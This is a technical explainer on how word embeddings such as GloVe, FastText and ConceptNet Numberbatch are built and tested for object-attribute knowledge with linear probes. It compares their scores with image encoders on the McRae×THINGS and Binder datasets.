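Ψ = Σ_i [ α_i ‖q_i − q̂_i‖² + Σ_j β_ij ‖q_i − q_j‖² ]

The symbols are:

- q̂_i is the original vector of word i, and q_i is its new vector.
- The inner sum runs over the words j that the graph links to word i.
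- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two vectors.
- α_i is the penalty for moving a word away from where the text put it, and β_ij is the penalty for leaving it far from a neighbour.

If the other vectors stay where they are, the best position for word i is a weighted average of its original vector and its neighbours:

q_i = (α_i q̂_i + Σ_j β_ij q_j) / (α_i + Σ_j β_ij)

Suppose "lemon" starts at (1, 0), and the graph links it to "yellow" and "sour", which both sit at (0, 1) and don't move. With all weights set to 1, the new vector is

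[(1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1)] / 3 = (1/3, 2/3)

The cosine of "lemon" with "yellow" rises from 0 to 0.89, and the penalty for "lemon" falls from 4 to 1.33. In practice the neighbours move too, so the program goes through the vocabulary repeatedly, and about ten rounds are enough. Faruqui and colleagues also set α to 1 and divide a total weight of 1 among a word's neighbours, which would move "lemon" only halfway, to (1/2, 1/2), with a cosine of 0.71.

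Retrofitting also changes the similarity between words that have no edge between them. Let "lemon", "canary" and "yellow" start at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and link the first two only to "yellow", which again stays fixed. With weights of 1, "lemon" moves to (1/2, 0, 1/2) and "canary" to (0, 1/2, 1/2). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5, and both now have a component of 1/2 in the "yellow" direction, the kind of shared direction that a test for "is yellow" needs.

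How much retrofitting helps depends on the graph. When Faruqui and colleagues retrofitted GloVe with WordNet's synonyms and broader and narrower terms, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 76.7 to 84.2 on a set of 65 noun pairs and from 73.7 to 75.9 on a set of 3,000 word pairs. With FrameNet, which groups words by very abstract situations and can put "push" together with "growth", the score on the larger set fell to 70.1. Both graphs lowered accuracy on grammatical analogies. With WordNet it fell from 67.0% to 58.6%, probably because edges based on meaning disrupt the regular spacing between forms such as "walk" and "walked".

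### Building Numberbatch

Speer and colleagues first retrofit GloVe and word2vec separately and set β according to ConceptNet's edge weights. They extend the method to terms that are in the graph but missing from the text vectors. Such a term has no original position, so its α is 0 and its vector depends entirely on its neighbours. This is how Numberbatch gets vectors for words in other languages, which ConceptNet links to their English translations.

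Next they subtract the mean of all the vectors and rescale each vector to length 1. This corrects for retrofitting's tendency to pull all the vectors towards highly connected terms such as "person". For example, if the vocabulary had only two words, with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), their cosine would be 0.8 because both have the same large first number. Subtracting the mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

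In the third step, Speer and colleagues join each word's GloVe and word2vec vectors into one vector of 600 numbers, many of them redundant, and use truncated SVD to reduce it to 300. Finally, they add back the sparsely connected nodes they had left out of the graph, giving each the average of its neighbours' vectors.

Speer and Lowry-Duda (2017), in *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2*, added a fallback for words that are still missing. The program removes letters from the end of the unknown word until the rest matches the beginning of some known words, then averages their vectors. An unknown "yuzus" would get the average vector of "yuzu" and any other known words that start with those letters. Like FastText's n-grams, this method uses spelling, but only the beginning of the word. Together with a second fallback for words borrowed from English, it raised the score on an English similarity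 task from 0.747 to 0.789. The competition's baseline, which also used a knowledge graph, scored 0.683.

As with FastText, "Numberbatch" can refer to several files. Luminoso's *ConceptNet Numberbatch* recommends version 19.08, which uses a later version of ConceptNet and adds vectors that fastText learned from film subtitles. Versions since 17.04 also include a step to reduce stereotypes. The fallback for missing words is in ConceptNet's code, not in the downloadable vectors, so a researcher who only looks words up in the file doesn't get it.

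### The labels disappear

The retrofitting formula uses each edge's weight but not its label, so HasProperty, UsedFor and IsA all pull two words together in the same way. ConceptNet records that yellow is a property of a banana and not a use for it, but retrofitting loses this distinction. It also loses the edge's direction, so (wheel, PartOf, car) has the same effect as (car, PartOf, wheel).

Edges for "has" and "lacks" would therefore both move a word towards the attribute. Speer and Lowry-Duda reduce this problem by deleting negative relations such as Antonym and NotUsedFor before retrofitting. Deletion stops those edges from pulling words together, but it doesn't push a word away from what it lacks. "Manx cat" would still move towards "cat", and "cat" towards "tail", even though Manx cats often have no tail.

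Some negations also enter the vectors because they are part of a word rather than a relation. ConceptNet's *Word Embeddings*, a series of blog posts, lists the closest neighbours of "otter" in an early release. "Otterless" has a cosine of 0.95 with "otter", while "raccoon dog", an animal, has 0.61. This is probably because the dictionary data link "otterless" to "otter" and to little else.

The vectors still have some use for relations without the labels. Numberbatch correctly answered 56.1% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, compared with 48.6% for word2vec and about 57% for the average applicant. Speer and colleagues point out that Numberbatch did this without representing what the relationships are, and they expect that using the labels would improve the result.

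### Frogs, snails and legs

*SemEval-2018 Task 10* (Krebs, Lenci and Paperno, 2018) describes a competition that came closer to testing knowledge of attributes. Each system received two words and a possible attribute, and had to decide whether the attribute belongs to the first word but not the second. The answer is yes for "frog, snail, legs" but no for "train, subway, rails", because trains and subways both run on rails. The organisers chose pairs of words with related meanings, so measuring the similarity between the two words doesn't help.

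Speer and Lowry-Duda (2018), in *Luminoso at SemEval-2018 Task 10*, entered a classifier with 15 features. They then found that a single rule using Numberbatch did practically as well:

s(frog, legs) − s(snail, legs) > 0.0961, where s(a, b) = √max(cos(a, b), 0)

If "legs" has a cosine of 0.16 with "frog" and 0.04 with "snail", the difference between the square roots is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the answer is yes. Cosines of 0.81 and 0.69 are also 0.12 apart, but their square roots differ by only 0.07, so the answer is no. The square root makes the rule sensitive to the difference between unrelated and somewhat related words, which matters most when the second thing lacks the attribute altogether.

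Each score below is the average of two F1 scores, one for "yes" answers and one for "no" answers. For "yes", F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get a "yes"). Two rows come from a rival entry, *BomJi at SemEval-2018 Task 10* (Santus, Biemann and Chersoni, 2018).

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline: which word is closer to the attribute? | 0.607 |
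| Five features from GloVe vectors (Santus and colleagues) | 0.66 |
| 13 features from word counts (Santus and colleagues) | 0.72 |
| Numberbatch, one threshold | 0.7355 |
| Luminoso's 15 features | 0.7368 |
| Best system in the competition | 0.75 |
| Human annotators | 0.90 |

The two Luminoso scores differ by far less than their standard error of 0.009. The larger gap between 0.607 and 0.7355 is harder to interpret because the baseline uses vectors from text alone and also has no threshold, so it almost always picks one of the two words even when both or neither have the attribute. The GloVe row is a fairer comparison and suggests that the graph helps, although Santus and colleagues used a different classifier. Without a graph, their features based on how often each word occurs near the attribute in 3.2 billion words of web text score nearly as well as Numberbatch. Ordinary writing evidently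 contains much of the information the task requires.

Across the competition, systems that combined word vectors with a knowledge base averaged 0.678, and those with word vectors alone averaged 0.638. Krebs and colleagues are reluctant to credit the knowledge bases, because the systems that used them also tended to use different learning methods. As an example of what text alone gets wrong, they note that "garlic" is close to "wings" because people eat garlic chicken wings, and shallow co-occurrence counts don't show that the wings belong to the chicken.

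ConceptNet's relation labels did not help with that in Luminoso's full classifier. The classifier included a model that estimates, for each relation separately, how likely it is to hold between a word and the attribute, but adding this model never improved results on the test data. HasA and HasProperty, seemingly the most relevant relations, got a weight of zero, while the catch-all RelatedTo got one of the largest weights. Speer and Lowry-Duda suspect overfitting, so the result is better evidence about this model and this test than about the value of labels in general.

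They also tried adding data on annotated objects in photographs, hoping to capture colours, materials and shapes. This did not improve results on the validation data and improved them only slightly on the test data, and they left it out. Colour was not a special weakness of the systems. Among the 50 questions that most systems got right, 13 had an adjective as the attribute, and nine of those were colours. Among the 50 that most got wrong, 25 had an adjective, and four of those were colours. Attributes that were parts, such as the handle that a door has and a gate may not, were more often among the hard questions.

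### Is Numberbatch text-only?

Numberbatch is not built from images, so it belongs on the language side of a comparison with image encoders. But sighted people supplied many of its facts as attributes of things. For example, a volunteer who types "a lemon is yellow" into a common-sense project is reporting something they have seen.

The same is true, less directly, of GloVe's training text, since most people who write about yellow lemons have seen one. But a food writer mentions the colour when it matters to the recipe, and a program has to infer from thousands of such mentions that yellow is typical of lemons. ConceptNet's volunteers stated it outright because the project was collecting obvious facts. This is a difference of degree, because GloVe's training text comes from the web, where dictionaries and encyclopedias also state such facts outright.

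How Numberbatch got its facts doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know whether word vectors can replace an image encoder as a source of facts about objects. It does matter when testing whether ordinary language contains enough information to learn what things are like, as the Appearance Hypothesis of Griffin and colleagues implies. GloVe and FastText are better evidence on that question, since Numberbatch's success could simply mean that someone had entered the answer in the knowledge graph.

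### How much of the test is already in ConceptNet?

The concern is stronger because the people who produced the McRae norms did almost the same task as ConceptNet's volunteers. Numberbatch scores 44.1 and GloVe 39.1 on the attribute test of Oneata and colleagues, which builds on those norms. Some of that five-point lead may come from facts that appear in both the graph and the test.

The SemEval task has the same weakness. Of its 5,062 manually checked questions, 1,531 came from the McRae norms, all of them about visual attributes. Krebs and colleagues used no attribute in both the training and the test questions, so that systems couldn't memorise the answers. But this doesn't guard against a system that comes with its own list of facts.

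No published study seems to have counted how many of the facts in the McRae norms are also edges in ConceptNet. The closest study compares ConceptNet with word associations, the words that come to mind when people read a cue such as "camping". Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021), in *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, found that only 15% of the links in a large set of associations are in ConceptNet, and 6% of ConceptNet's English links are in the associations. ConceptNet has both words for 95% of the association links, so most of the missing links are between words it already contains.

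Wholesale copying therefore looks unlikely, but associations are only a rough proxy for attributes. People may well answer "tent" to "camping", but a tent is not an attribute of camping in the way that yellow is an attribute of lemons. Feature norms are closer in form to what ConceptNet's volunteers wrote, so their overlap with the graph is probably higher than 15%. Liu and colleagues also counted only exact word matches, which misses links that the two sources phrase differently.

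*The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) extracts part–whole pairs such as "tail, dog" from the McRae norms. It also extracts them from ConceptNet, for the objects in McRae and in THINGS, the collection of object concepts that Oneata and colleagues use. With these two sets, it would be easy to count how many pairs are in both.

Even a complete count would understate how much the graph can help, because an edge can be useful without encoding the fact in question. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke give the example of "eaten in summer". A model that has learned that apples, bananas, oranges and pears have this attribute can guess that peaches do too, from their similarity alone. An edge recording that a peach is a fruit would make that guess easier, although it contains nothing about summer.

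However, the five points may not come from the graph. Numberbatch also contains word2vec, and combining two sets of text vectors may be an improvement in itself. Because ConceptNet and the code that builds the vectors are public, someone could separate these explanations by building Numberbatch three times: once with no graph, once with the full graph, and once after deleting every edge that encodes a fact in the test.

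## How an attribute is read out of a vector

GloVe's vector for "lemon" has no entry for "yellow", so researchers test whether it encodes the colour by training a small classifier on the vectors of things that are yellow and things that are not, then testing it on things left out of the training. They need a table of correct answers, a vector for every concept and a score that corrects for lucky guesses. Each of these involves choices, some of which treat word vectors differently from image encoders.

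### Filling the gaps in the norms

Feature norms make a poor answer key because people leave out true attributes when they list features. The McRae norms, for example, don't list teeth for cats, so a program that correctly predicted that cats have teeth would be scored as wrong.

The norms also record how many of 30 people listed each feature, but these counts don't fill the gaps, because a count of zero can mean either that the feature is false or that nobody thought of it. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) used the counts to measure which of two opposites, such as "warm" and "cool", people associate with a concept. Most concepts that have one of the two features in the norms lack the other, so most of the preferences came out close to 0 or 1.

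Oneata and colleagues therefore built a complete table, McRae×THINGS. They started with the 2,524 attributes in the norms, dropped those with fewer than five concepts, and merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", which left 278. The concepts come from a larger collection, *THINGS*, for which Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) selected 1,854 objects that can be photographed and named with an American English noun. They gathered 26,107 photographs, at least 12 of each object.

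A table of 1,854 concepts and 278 attributes has 515,412 cells. Oneata and colleagues had GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, fill in every one, at a cost of $127.64. Each question gave the model a concept, a short definition and an attribute, and asked whether the attribute is a common trait of the concept. They report how three attributes grew:

| Attribute | Concepts in the norms | Concepts in McRae×THINGS |
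|---|---|---|
| tastes good | 28 | 335 |
| lays eggs | 39 | 83 |
| is dangerous | 121 | 299 |

Part of this growth comes from having more concepts. If the older counts are out of all 541 concepts in the norms, the share of things that taste good rose from 5% to 18%, which the longer list alone doesn't explain. The share of things that lay eggs fell from 7% to 4%, and that of dangerous things from 22% to 16%, perhaps because animals make up less of the longer list.

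### A language model's answers as the answer key

Oneata and colleagues checked GPT-4o against the human answers for ten attributes, one of each type. It agreed with 94–100% of the cases in which people had listed the attribute. The check measures only recall, so it can only detect attributes that GPT-4o missed. A program that answered "yes" to all 515,412 questions would have scored 100%. Even if GPT-4o agreed on all 28 concepts that people called tasty, its 307 other "yes" answers for "tastes good" would remain unchecked. The McRae norms have also been public since 2005, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them, in which case the check is partly a test of memory.

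Some cells in the table have no clear answer. For example, it marks corkscrews as not dangerous and tomato sauce as not sweet, and Oneata and colleagues call such cases ambiguous.

Random mistakes in the table would lower every model's score by a similar amount, but mistakes that come from the way people write could bias the comparison between word vectors and image encoders. GPT-4o learned from images as well as text, but it is chiefly a language model, and here it was given only words. Suppose writers usually call a certain heron blue although it looks grey in most photographs. GPT-4o might mark it as blue. GloVe, which learned from similar text, would probably lead to the same answer and get credit for it, while an image encoder that grouped the heron with grey things would lose credit.

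So the answer key probably favors models that learned from text. This bias would be a reason to distrust a narrow win for word vectors, but it can't explain why they score lower than the best image encoders.

### Ratings for 155 concepts

Oneata and colleagues also used a second dataset, published by Jeffrey Binder and colleagues in 2016, in which all the answers come from people. Binder's team gave participants a fixed list of about 65 kinds of experience, such as brightness, pain, and movement of the upper or lower body, rather than letting them list whatever came to mind. Participants rated how strongly they associated each one with a concept on a seven-level scale, and the final rating is the average across participants. With this method, every concept gets a rating for every attribute, including attributes that are hard to put into words, and the ratings record how strong each association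 is.

The drawback of Binder's list is its small size. Many of its 534 concepts are not objects that one could photograph, and only 155 are also in THINGS. McRae×THINGS has twelve times that number.

### The linear probe

The program that learns an attribute from such a table is usually a linear probe. For a concept with vector x, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

and predicts that the concept has the attribute if p is above 1/2. Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector, and b is a single extra number. Training adjusts only w and b. The vector x stays frozen, so whatever the probe finds must already have been there.

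Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with lemon at (0.9, 0.2) and hammer at (0.1, 0.8), and a probe for "tastes sour" had learned w = (4, −3) and b = −1. For lemon, w · x + b is 3.6 − 0.6 − 1 = 2, which gives p = 0.88. For hammer, it is 0.4 − 2.4 − 1 = −3, which gives p = 0.05. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far each concept lies along that direction. If the vectors for sour things share a "sour" step, as the theory of Korchinski and colleagues predicts, training should find a direction close to that step.

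Oneata and colleagues trained a separate probe for each attribute and each model. They split the concepts into five parts with equal shares of positive cases, then trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, until each part had been used as the test. They repeated this with a new split and averaged the ten results. For "tastes good", each probe trains on about 268 tasty concepts and 1,215 others, and is tested on about 67 tasty concepts and 304 others. Since no test concept appears in the training set, memorising that lemons taste good does not help a probe classify peaches.

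A linear probe can miss an attribute that depends on a combination of numbers no single direction captures. Earlier work cited by Oneata and colleagues read attributes out of word vectors more accurately with small neural networks. Oneata and colleagues used only linear probes because many attributes have too few positive examples to train anything larger.

They also trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. With long vectors and a rare attribute, some direction will often separate the training concepts perfectly. Doubling the weights then always improves the fit to the training data, so there is no best solution, and training ends when the software stops, after at most 1,000 rounds. The resulting direction may depend a good deal on chance features of the training concepts.

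### Scoring a probe

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Only 83 of the 1,854 concepts lay eggs, so a probe that never predicted "lays eggs" would be right 95.5% of the time. Oneata and colleagues use F1 instead, which, as in the SemEval competition, combines precision (how many "yes" predictions are right) with recall (how many true cases the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

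Suppose the probe for "tastes good" predicts "yes" for 60 of the roughly 371 test concepts and is right about 48 of them. Its precision is 48/60, or 80%. The test has 67 tasty concepts, so its recall is 48/67, or 71.6%, and its F1 is 75.6%. The probe that never predicts "lays eggs" has zero recall, so its F1 is also zero.

Random guessing gets a higher F1 on common attributes than on rare ones. Of the 1,854 concepts, 335 (18.1%) taste good. If we answered "yes" for a random 18.1% of all concepts, about 18.1% of those answers would be right, and they would cover about 18.1% of the concepts that taste good, so precision, recall and F1 would all be about 18.1%. For "lays eggs", the same strategy gives 4.5%. F1 selectivity is the probe's F1 minus this expected score, so the probe in the example has a selectivity of 75.6 − 18.1 = 57.5 points.

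The amount subtracted averages 11.4 points over all 278 attributes, which implies that a typical attribute applies to roughly one concept in nine. A perfect set of probes would therefore score 88.6, not 100.

This correction is lenient because other ways of guessing score higher than guessing at the base rate. Answering "yes" to everything gives a precision of 18.1% and a recall of 100% on "tastes good", for an F1 of 30.6%. A probe that has learned nothing and always answers "yes" would therefore still score 12.5 points after the subtraction.

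As a second safeguard, Oneata and colleagues test an untrained copy of the image encoder SigLIP with random internal settings, which still scores 15.4. An untrained network preserves some of what is in the pixels, so photographs with similar colours and textures get similar vectors, and a probe can use that similarity. Random word vectors would give a probe nothing comparable to use. "Lemon" and "lime" would be no more alike than "lemon" and "hammer", so the probe could only guess on new words. The first 15 points or so of an image encoder's score may therefore reflect the photographs more than anything the encoder learned, though trained encoders need not get those points in the same way.

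### A lookup, a dozen photographs or ten sentences

A probe needs one vector per concept, and the method for getting it depends on the model. For GloVe, FastText and Numberbatch, Oneata and colleagues looked up the word's vector in the model's file. For image encoders, they used the photographs of the concept from THINGS, averaged the last layer's output over all regions of each photograph, and then averaged over the photographs. For Gemma and DeBERTa, they had GPT-4o write short sentences containing the word and averaged the word's vectors over ten of them.

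These methods differ in how well they distinguish between the meanings of a word. THINGS has a separate entry for each meaning, such as "bow3". McRae×THINGS marks this bow as not made of wood, so it is presumably a ribbon and not the weapon. Photographs of ribbons make the meaning clear, but every entry for "bow" gets the same GloVe vector, as do both kinds of "bat". GPT-4o had a definition when it filled in the table, so word vectors that combine all of a word's meanings are tested on the attributes of only one.

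Sentences can also show which meaning of a word is intended, provided they use the word in that sense. The published prompt for generating the sentences includes the word but no definition, so GPT-4o may have written about the wrong meaning of some ambiguous words.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives an idea of how much ambiguity can reduce a probe's accuracy. He trained probes to predict where places are and when historical figures died. One set of vectors averaged the words in each name. Another set, trained on the same text, had a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so each vector belonged to one particular place or person. R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, was higher with the article vectors, rising from 0.61 to 0.79 for latitude and from 0.65 to 0.80 for year of death. Neither set depended on context. However, names of people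 and places are unusually ambiguous, while most object names in THINGS are more like "hammer", which has one main meaning, than "bow", which has several. The loss from ambiguity on McRae×THINGS is therefore probably much smaller.

### What the photographs give away

An image encoder also receives a picture of the lemon, so a probe for "is yellow" can succeed because the encoder detects yellow pixels, even if it learned nothing about what colour lemons usually are. A probe on a word vector can succeed only if the vector already stores the colour.

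*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tested how much difference this makes. The study collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical colours, and trained probes to predict the colour for kinds not in the training set. With a mid-sized version of DINOv2, the probes were right 77.0% of the time on colour pictures and 43.8% of the time on greyscale pictures with the brightness evened out. Always guessing the most common colour would be right 14% of the time.

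So the encoder connects objects with their usual colours, but a large part of the score on ordinary photographs comes from seeing the colour. To check whether greyscale pictures retained traces of the original colour, Chen and colleagues took pictures of objects in the wrong colour and turned those grey as well. On average across five encoders, the probes could not recover the false colour but could still recover the usual one.

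Probes on the image encoders Swin-V2 and CLIP wrongly predicted that tablecloths have four legs, probably because photographs of tablecloths usually include a table. Co-occurrence in text similarly puts "garlic" close to "wings".

### How much depends on the extraction

For a contextual language model there is no obvious place to take the vector from, and the choice matters a great deal. Oneata and colleagues tried many options for Gemma, including these:

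| How they made the Gemma vector | F1 selectivity |
|---|---|
| Word alone, input layer | 18.8 |
| The same, with a space before the word | 32.8 |
| Ten sentences, first layer | 36.5 |
| Ten sentences, last layer | 44.9 |
| The same, using only the last piece of the word | 48.8 |
| The same, averaged over layers 9 to 18 | 49.8 |

The space matters because Gemma splits words into pieces, and a word's first piece is different after a space than at the start of a text. "Aardvark" becomes "aard" and "vark". The last piece works best, perhaps because Gemma processes text from left to right and hasn't processed the whole word until it reaches "vark".

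The sentences could have included the answers, for example that lemons are sour. Oneata and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write another set that avoided each concept's known attributes. With 50 sentences per word, the score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8, so Gemma's result doesn't depend much on such hints.

The same model can thus score anywhere from 19 to 50, a wider gap than that between the best and worst trained models in the study. Oneata and colleagues report the best setting, and they seem to have picked it by its score on the same test, which gives Gemma and DeBERTa a small advantage. The word vectors have no settings to tune beyond the choice of file. Oneata and colleagues didn't tune the image encoders either and used only their last layer, although another layer might have worked better. Chen and colleagues compared the layers of five encoders and found that the typical colour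 was often easier to read out in the middle layers than at the end, especially in ViT-MAE.

### When a vector has more numbers than there are concepts

For the Binder ratings, the probe predicts a number rather than "yes" or "no", so it uses w · x + b directly as the predicted rating. The score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 2 points on the rating scale give an RMSE of √(6/3), or about 1.41.

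With five-fold cross-validation, each of these probes trains on about 124 of the 155 concepts. A GloVe vector has 300 numbers, so the probe has to fit 300 weights using only those 124 ratings. The same problem arises with two weights and one training concept. If that concept has the vector (2, 1) and a rating of 5, and we leave out b, the weights (2, 1) fit it perfectly, but so do (0, 5) and (2.5, 0). For a new concept at (1, 2), these three solutions predict 4, 10 and 2.5.

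Regularisation would normally help here, and Oneata and colleagues used none. The standard software then picks the smallest weights that fit, which are (2, 1) in the example. It reproduces all 124 training ratings exactly, including whatever is accidental about them, and how badly this affects new concepts depends partly on the length of the vectors. In the textbook case of vectors filled with independent random numbers, noise in the ratings adds

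σ² n / (p − n − 1)

to the squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of training concepts and p the length of the vectors. With 124 concepts this is 0.71σ² for 300 numbers but only 0.14σ² for 1,024, the length of a DINOv2 vector in the version that Oneata and colleagues used. Another part of the error grows with length, because 124 examples determine a smaller share of a longer list of weights. Real vectors are far from random, so it is hard to say which models come out ahead.

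The set-up suggests that vector length affects the Binder results, but Oneata and colleagues did not test this. They also ran an easier version of the task, in which a concept counts as having an attribute if its rating is above the median. Numberbatch and Swin-V2 tie on this version, with an F1 selectivity of 23.9 each, but Swin-V2 has the lower error on the original ratings (0.74 against 0.83). Either the regression favours Swin-V2's longer vectors, or the easier version discards detail that Swin-V2 captures better. Length alone is not enough for a good score, since the untrained SigLIP produces vectors as long as the trained one's but has twice the error.

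The best available evidence from vectors of matched length comes from Barenholtz's probes for places and historical figures. Besides word vectors, he tested two contextual language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, whose vectors have thousands of numbers. Compressing these vectors to 300 numbers each, the same length as GloVe's, lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.03. The models' lead over GloVe was between 0.20 and 0.41, so length explained very little of it.

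But his probes had more than 25,000 training examples and used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Length should matter least under those two conditions, and the Binder regressions meet neither. Repeating them with a ridge penalty would be easy, and Chen and colleagues used a similar penalty in their colour probes. The vectors could also be compressed, but 124 concepts span at most 123 directions, so the compression would have to go below that number or draw on all 1,854 concepts in THINGS. Until someone does one of these, small differences in Binder error between word vectors and image encoders are weak evidence. The problem affects McRae×THINGS less because its probes train on about 1,483 concepts.

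### Reading an attribute off a line

It is also possible to get an attribute out of word vectors without training a probe. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, start from pairs of opposites. The line from "small" to "large" should point in the direction of increasing size, so the position of "horse" along it should indicate how big horses are. To depend less on any one word, they use three words for each end and average the nine differences:

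d = (1/9) Σ_i Σ_j (a_i − b_j)

size(x) = x · d

Here the a_i are the vectors for "large", "big" and "huge", the b_j are those for "small", "little" and "tiny", and x is the vector of the animal.

This can be more informative than cosine similarity. For example, dolphins and alligators are fairly similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are. Suppose the vector for dolphin is (3, 1) and the vector for alligator is (3, 4), while the line for size is (2, 0) and the line for danger is (0, 2). Both animals then score 6 for size, but the dolphin scores 2 for danger and the alligator scores 8. The cosine similarity of the two animals is 0.82, which combines both comparisons into one number.

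Grand and colleagues ran 52 tests of this kind on GloVe, using the version trained on 42 billion tokens. Each test took one category, such as animals, cities or professions, and one feature, such as size, danger or cost, and compared the positions on the line with ratings from 25 people. The median correlation was 0.47. In a typical test, the line put 65% of pairs in the same order as the raters did, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied widely, with a correlation of 0.94 for ordering first names by gender and −0.15 for ordering cities by cost. Of the 52 tests, 32 were statistically significant. Median correlations were lower for BERT, a contextual language model (0.42), FastText (0.41) and word2vec (0.33).

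A few obvious cases, such as whales and mice, could have produced these correlations by themselves, so Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme items from each successful test. The median correlation in those tests fell from 0.61 to 0.47, which means the lines also order the less obvious cases to some extent.

Both ends of the line are necessary. With only "large", "big" and "huge", or only their opposites, the median correlation was 0.06. The vectors for "large" and "small" presumably share a lot of information unrelated to size, such as that both words are common adjectives, and subtracting one vector from the other removes it.

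Semantic projection and a linear probe both end in a dot product, x · d for projection and x · w for the probe. But training fits w to the labels, so w can reflect anything that correlates with them, including a concept's category. Grand and colleagues fixed d before looking at ratings, and information that only distinguishes animals from tools cannot order animals by size. Their results are therefore good evidence that GloVe contains some graded knowledge of features, even though the correlations are moderate.

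However, this method works only for attributes that have opposites, and "is yellow", "has 4 legs" and "is used for cutting" don't. It also requires vectors for words like "small" in the same space as the object vectors. An encoder trained only on images has no word vectors, so a comparison that includes such encoders has to use trained probes.

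## How the three word embeddings score against image-trained encoders

Oneata and colleagues ran such probes on 17 sets of vectors. On McRae×THINGS, GloVe, FastText and Numberbatch all scored below the best image encoders, though Numberbatch came close to some good ones. The first score in the table is F1 selectivity on that dataset, where perfect probes would score 88.6. The second is the error on the Binder ratings, so lower is better. The third is F1 selectivity on the easier Binder task, where the probes only predict whether a rating is above the median.

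| Model | Learned from | McRae×THINGS | Binder error | Binder, above median? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, image side | images and captions | 50.1 | 0.71 | 25.2 |
| PaliGemma | images and text | 49.9 | 0.73 | 25.0 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 | 0.67 | 25.7 |
| CLIP, image side | images and captions | 48.4 | 0.74 | 25.5 |
| Swin-V2 | images and class labels | 47.0 | 0.74 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | images and text | 46.8 | 0.79 | 24.1 |
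| DeBERTa | text | 45.5 | 0.68 | 25.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | images and text | 45.0 | 0.83 | 23.2 |
| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 | 0.80 | 22.7 |
| Numberbatch | text and a knowledge graph | 44.1 | 0.83 | 23.9 |
| Max ViT (14 million images) | images and class labels | 43.3 | 0.84 | 21.5 |
| CLIP, text side | images and captions | 43.0 | 0.81 | 21.9 |
| FastText | text | 40.2 | 0.91 | 22.9 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 | 0.89 | 23.3 |
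| ViT-MAE | images | 35.6 | 0.94 | 18.8 |
| Max ViT (1.3 million images) | images and class labels | 29.0 | 1.37 | 10.4 |
| SigLIP, untrained | nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 | 9.3 |

PaliGemma, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL can write about pictures, but the scores are for their image encoders alone. (Oneata and colleagues describe Swin-V2 as trained without labels, which appears to be a mistake.)

### An eleven-point gap

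GloVe scores 11 points lower than SigLIP, the best image encoder. Even SigLIP reaches only 57% of the perfect score, and GloVe reaches 44%. FastText closes a tenth of the gap between them and Numberbatch closes 45%, although some of Numberbatch's gain may come from facts in both ConceptNet and the test.

Most of the gap comes from false alarms. Suppose 100 concepts have some attribute, and each probe has exactly the average precision and recall for its model:

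| Vectors | Concepts found, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 51 | 47 |
| FastText | 51 | 41 |
| Numberbatch | 54 | 37 |
| DINOv2 | 54 | 36 |
| Swin-V2 | 54 | 26 |
| SigLIP | 58 | 28 |
| Gemma | 57 | 26 |

Nearly half of GloVe's "yes" answers are wrong, compared with about a third of SigLIP's. Numberbatch and DINOv2 are almost equal both in the share of their "yes" answers that are wrong and in the share of true cases they find. Swin-V2 finds no more of the true cases than Numberbatch does, and scores higher only because it gives fewer wrong "yes" answers.

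Image-trained encoders don't always score higher than GloVe. ViT-MAE and the smaller-data version of Max ViT, both trained on the same 1.3 million photographs, score lower. Max ViT gains 14 points when trained on 14 million photographs in many more classes, which is more than the gap between GloVe and SigLIP.

The overall scores come without margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether small differences are meaningful. Oneata and colleagues also tested a second CLIP-style encoder, trained on a different collection of images and captions, which offers a rough guide. It scored 47.7, compared with 48.4 for the original CLIP. If changing the training data moves the score by 0.7, the differences are too small to rank DINOv2 above Numberbatch (0.4) or SigLIP above Gemma (0.3).

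### Smaller gaps on the Binder ratings

On the easier Binder task, GloVe gets a raw F1 of 73.9, only 1.9 points behind SigLIP (75.8) and slightly ahead of DINOv2 (73.2). Guessing gets about 50, because half the concepts are above the median by construction.

GloVe's lead over DINOv2 is too small to be meaningful. With 155 concepts, the score for a single attribute has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. Averaging over about 65 attributes reduces that error less than it would if each attribute used different concepts.

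The original ratings separate the models more. GloVe's error is 0.89 and SigLIP's is 0.71, and Numberbatch closes a third of the gap between them. DINOv2, at 0.80, now clearly beats GloVe. The regression is unregularised, so a model's score may depend partly on how many numbers its vectors contain, which makes comparisons between word vectors and image encoders shaky here. Numberbatch's lead over GloVe is more reliable because both have 300 numbers per word.

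The two large text-only models, Gemma and DeBERTa, have the lowest errors of all. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o's answers, which McRae×THINGS uses, don't strongly favour models that learned from text. If they did, Gemma and DeBERTa should do relatively worse on Binder, where people supplied the answers, but they do relatively better. The evidence is weak because Binder also covers things like emotions and time, which photographs may not show well.

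### Gemma gets there without images

Gemma, which was trained only on text to predict the next word, closes 97% of the gap between GloVe and SigLIP on McRae×THINGS. So a lack of images can't be the only reason static vectors score low.

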